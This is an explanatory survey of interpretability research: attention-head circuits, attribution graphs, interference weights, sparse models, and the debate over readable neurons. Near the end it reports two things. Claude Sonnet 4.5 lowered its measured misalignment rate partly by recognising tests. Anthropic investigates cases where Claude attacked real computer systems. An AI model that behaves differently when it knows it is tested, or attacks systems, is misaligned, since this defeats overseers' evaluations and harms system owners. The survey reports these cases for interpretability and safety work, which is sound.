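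Lieberum and colleagues identified 32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks in Chinchilla 70B that account for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the right letter's logit in multiple-choice questions. When they patched the activations of all 45 components from one question into another, the model mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question. Some of these components are "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. These heads get their information from "content gatherers", earlier heads that attend to the text of the right answer. Merullo and colleagues borrowed the term "content gatherer" because heads in GPT-2 Medium, a model about 200 times smaller, seemed to play a similar role in the coloured-objects task.

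Lieberum and colleagues then investigated how the correct letter heads select a letter. They hypothesised that the query represents something like "third item in the list", and that each letter's key represents its place in the list. They found that three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough to preserve the heads' performance. If those dimensions represent places in a list, they should also work when the list has different labels.

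| Change to the prompt | Result with the three dimensions |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introduction | About the same as before |
| Random capital letters instead of A, B, C and D | Recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers instead of letters | The heads did not seem to contribute |

The model itself did poorly on questions with numbered options, so the last result is weaker evidence about the heads than the second. The heads seem to combine a partly general representation of place in a list with something specific to the letters A to D. The localisation claim held up well in a large model, but the description of what the heads compute applied only partly outside the usual format.

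### Predicting a larger model's circuit

If larger models fill the same roles with different components, a small model's circuit might still help researchers find them. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, learn a translation between the components of two models. They start with a list of scores for how important each head and MLP block in the smaller model is to a task, then multiply it by a matrix:

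predicted scores for the larger model = scores for the smaller model × W

Each entry of W sets how much the importance of one component in the smaller model contributes to the predicted importance of one component in the larger model. To train W, the researchers convert the predicted scores into a mask over components, similar to Edge Pruning's mask over edges, and adjust W instead of the mask. They have to run the larger model many times during training, but they don't need to know its circuit. In the most demanding test, they trained W on five tasks and used it to predict the circuit for a sixth.

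They scored the results by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The table gives their figures for a multiple-choice task. "Direct search" means scoring the larger model's own components. The prediction is the best result from up to three ways of choosing the training tasks. An untrained W scores 0.25 (0.28 for the last pair), so the final column subtracts this from both scores before dividing one by the other.

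| Models | Prediction | Direct search | Prediction as share of direct search | Share after subtracting the untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

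The success from 1B to 3B is partly due to a weak comparison. Direct search on the 3B model barely did better than an untrained W, scoring 0.28 on IOI, 0.26 on addition and 0.25 on subtraction. Shao and colleagues suggest that smaller models may give cleaner importance scores than larger ones.

The smaller model's circuit provided useful information in that case. Shuffling its importance scores before applying a W trained on other tasks reduced the result for multiple choice from 0.48 to 0.27. But for IOI, the result fell only from 0.31 to 0.28, so most of that low result did not depend on which components mattered in the smaller model.

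The prediction failed on IOI between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Medium. Direct search on the larger model scored 1.42, while the prediction scored 0.25 with a W trained on other tasks and 0.22 with one trained on IOI itself. Yet researchers working by hand had found the same kinds of head in these two models. They could recognise each head's role from what it attends to and which other heads it influences, but the importance scores include neither.

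## Circuits in large models

Attention heads and MLP blocks are awkward units for explaining a model as large as Chinchilla, because each has many functions. Most recent work on large models therefore uses smaller units.

### A graph for one prompt

The single neuron is a smaller unit, but many neurons respond to inputs that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons and using each neuron for several concepts. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic address this by building a replacement model. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the original model's MLP blocks using a much larger set of units called features. Only a few features are active on any token, and researchers label each one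 by looking at the texts that activate it most.

The replacement model is only an approximation. In an 18-layer test model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the features' reconstruction of it. They also hold every head's attention pattern fixed as it was in the original run. With these corrections, the replacement model exactly reproduces the original's output on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it provides no evidence that the features are the right ones.

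Holding the attention patterns fixed also makes it possible to calculate how much one feature directly affects another:

influence of A on B = activation of A × combined strength of the direct paths from A to B

In an attribution graph, the edges are these influences, and the nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. Researchers remove the weakest nodes, group features with similar labels, and treat the result as a hypothesis. They test it by changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph.

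### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found the two paths for addition there too. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could find the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

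The graph contains the two-step route. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features together activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to the Austin features, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut as well.

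When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model, the Austin features became less active, as the graph predicts. In a stricter test, they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for China produced "Beijing", though places other than US states sometimes needed a stronger signal.

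These swaps are good evidence for the second step. When the researchers replaced an intermediate result, the answer changed to the one the two-step account predicts, whereas a memorised link between Dallas and Austin gives no reason to expect "Sacramento". The swaps don't show how much of the ordinary answer depends on the two-step route and how much on the shortcut. Other places needed stronger signals, which suggests that the model's procedure may be less general than "find the region, then name its capital".

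### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, without a fixed criterion, and the published examples come from that quarter. If the method works best where a model's computation is tidy, these examples will make the model look more algorithmic than it usually is.

Even a successful graph can omit much of the computation. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives a total input of 6, made up of 2 from the Texas features, 1.5 from the capital-promoting features, 1 from Dallas and 1.5 from error terms. A quarter of the input is then unexplained, because error terms are fixed numbers with no incoming edges to show what produced them. The missing part might be more of the same two-step route or a different method that the features fail to capture.

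The graphs also hold the attention patterns fixed, so they can show that information about Texas reached the last word, but not why the heads attended to the position it came from. In some algorithms, how the heads find the right position is the most important part. For an induction head, such a graph would show which word the head copied but not how it found that word.

Even a complete graph for one prompt also can't establish a general algorithm. It shows which features were active on that prompt, but the model might rely on the memorised shortcut for a more famous city or use other features when the question is worded differently. The California swap gives some evidence of generality because it shows that the last step works with other states. To claim that Claude answers such questions in two steps, researchers would need to repeat this kind of swap across many cities and wordings and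 report how often it fails.

### Connections that never matter

Weights are the same on every prompt, so a researcher might hope to get a general description by reading the connections between features directly. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, show why this can mislead. They trained a transformer with one layer, four heads and 2.9 million parameters, and calculated the direct connection between every pair of units that communicate through the residual stream. They call these connections virtual weights. For an input token and a possible next token, for example,

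virtual weight = (vector the input token writes to the stream) · (vector that reads the next token's logit from the stream)

The stream in this model has 256 dimensions, but the vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. At most 256 vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so most pairs of tokens have a nonzero virtual weight whether or not it is useful for prediction. The same happens on a smaller scale if five words share a plane, with their directions 72° apart, and each word should predict only its own follower. If each follower's logit is read along its word's direction, the intended virtual weight is 1, but each word also has a weight of about 0.31 (cos 72°) to the followers of its two neighbours. Anyone reading the weights would conclude that the model had learned those pairings too.

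Turner and colleagues define interference weights as connections of this kind that are irrelevant to the model's behaviour or make it worse. Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model must predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, but this weight has little effect because the other paths outweigh it. The model predicts "E" correctly only because several contributions combine. The direct path from the input gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP block to "ATION", but only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three.

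Turner and colleagues used two measures to separate such connections from useful ones. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities, based on the approximate KL divergence between the outputs with and without that weight. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when they remove the weight, so it is negative for a harmful one. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", an even more common continuation.

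Reading weights can also suggest the wrong algorithm for a feature. One feature in the model is active on line breaks in repeated blocks of code. It depends on attention to detect code, and negative weights keep it from responding to other kinds of white space. But its largest positive input weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it counts how far along it is. This is misleading because position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel, leaving a nearly constant sum.

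The researchers could remove the least effective 70% of the virtual weights while raising the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. The model still wasn't readable, because writing out every connection separately had increased the number of weights from 2.9 million to about 331 million, and tens of per cent of them helped the model. That leaves tens of millions of useful connections in a model with one layer. Turner and colleagues suspect that better units would need fewer connections, but they haven't found such units.

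Researchers originally studied one prompt at a time because of interference. An attribution graph includes only features that are active on the prompt, so it omits connections between features that never occur together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together. The graphs avoid much of the interference problem, but they don't provide the general description that researchers would need to claim that a model uses an algorithm on all prompts.

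### Training models to have smaller circuits

Another approach is to train models that have fewer connections to explain. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while keeping most weights at exactly zero, up to about 999 in every 1,000. They tested the models on simple tasks with two possible completions, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of units that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

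The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model must output the matching closing mark. Researchers can read these steps almost directly from the weights, much as they did in the networks trained on modular addition, but this model learned from real code.

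The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Larger models gave a better trade-off between ability and circuit size, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, which found that circuits in sparse models can be small and interpretable yet unfaithful to what the model computes. As the experiments with agreement templates showed, sparsity also doesn't guarantee that a model uses a separate, stable circuit for each task.

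Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, offer a much cheaper method that starts from a finished model. They give every attention connection between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed, and continue training with the goal

minimise the number of open gates, while keeping the loss at or below a chosen limit

The loss limit was slightly above each model's original loss, at 3.50 compared with 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 compared with 2.25 for OLMo-7B. After training, GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo-7B used 0.44%.

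They then gave GPT-2 a prompt with a string of letters followed by the same string without its last letter, which the model had to supply. Accounting for 90% of the preference for the right letter took 61 heads in the original model and nine in the sparse model, where each of the nine attended to a single earlier position. Across the other tasks and both models, circuits in the sparse versions had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. Attribution graphs became simpler too. On "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original GPT-2.

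Draye and colleagues identify the nine heads as induction heads because each attends a fixed distance back. But on this prompt, a head that always copied from that distance would look the same as one that searched for the previous occurrence of the current letter. Varying the gap between the two strings would distinguish the two algorithms.

The nine heads may not explain the original GPT-2. The extra training lets the model reorganise its connections, so the sparse circuit might be the core of the original 61 heads or a new arrangement that gives the same answers. The similar loss doesn't show which. This wouldn't matter to a company that deployed the sparse model itself, but anyone using it to explain the original would be relying on another replacement model, and would have to test its explanations by intervening on the original. OpenAI's researchers tried to make such tests possible by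 training sparse models whose internal representations correspond to those of an existing ordinary model.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Replacement models and sparse training both assume that the original network's units are too tangled to study. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, including evidence that Cammarata had helped to publish. The most famous example was a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

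Cammarata attributes most of InceptionV1's other unreadable neurons to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after standard improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

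These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In Cammarata's view, the neuron's job grew by reasonable steps, and most apparent mixtures have a similar history. But almost any two inputs have something in common, so a researcher who looks for a connection after seeing them will often find one. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages shift with the thresholds and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

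*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper Goodfire published in November, tests the idea by prediction. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many MLP blocks called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict a neuron's strong activations token by token well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. The descriptions also made it possible to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

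The repair test is the most informative of these. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a vague description such as "sport" would rule out most of it. The repair test replaces a neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description, so the description has to capture what the rest of the network uses. However, the test applies only to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

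*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked the sparsity result on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), the share kept fell as models grew, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The number kept still rose, because larger models have many more neurons.

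| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's figure also leaves out the model's shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues didn't ablate it. When inneratom-ai counted it, the share of active neurons that the model kept rose from about 8% to about 18%. These results are compatible with the claim that a neuron has a readable job, but they show that a full account of one prediction in a large dense model would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had a perfect label.

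Two researchers criticised the October essay before the technical paper appeared. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' internal computation that anyone understands at below 0.01%. After both publications were out, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) pointed out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished architectures, though it seems reasonable to expect some of them to transfer.

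The neuron results and the interference results may both be right. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress information in the residual stream, where they most need the space, but not in MLP neurons, because doing it everywhere would create too much noise. If so, researchers could label the neurons one by one and still be misled by the connections between them. A claim that a network runs an algorithm is about how its units work together, and labels for single neurons did not settle that for arithmetic.

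### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team includes Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who led the work on modular addition and ACDC. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several technical reasons:

- Superposition remains unsolved, especially where a concept is spread over several layers.
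- Methods that break activations into features leave a significant error, which shows no sign of going away.
- Because of self-repair, interventions don't give clean information about what a component does.
- Models increasingly work through long chains of reasoning, conversations and calls to outside tools, so the algorithms to be explained are more complex.
- Inherently interpretable models show no sign of becoming cheap enough for the most advanced systems.

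Goodfire's results are mainly relevant to the first two reasons. Readable neurons would remove the need for a separate set of features. But self-repair would still complicate ablations, and a neuron's label doesn't explain a decision that a model reaches over thousands of tokens.

The Google DeepMind team also argues that partial understanding is often enough. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the measured rate dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that represented this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. They found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, without working out the circuit that used it. The DeepMind team doesn't rule out that full reverse-engineering could succeed with more time, and calls it one bet among several. But it wants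 researchers to judge that work by results on practical tasks, which can include predicting what an intervention will do.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of Lindsey's reasons concern urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less about what they are doing. Anthropic also needs to investigate actual misbehaviour, including cases where Claude attacked real computer systems, and these investigations often depend on knowing what the model was internally representing when it acted.

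Google DeepMind's technical reasons count against the available methods for finding algorithms in large models, but neither announcement shows that such models lack algorithms. Most of Anthropic's reasons would apply even if those methods worked well but slowly. Lindsey's team still plans basic research on how models think and generalise, at levels of description other than individual circuits.
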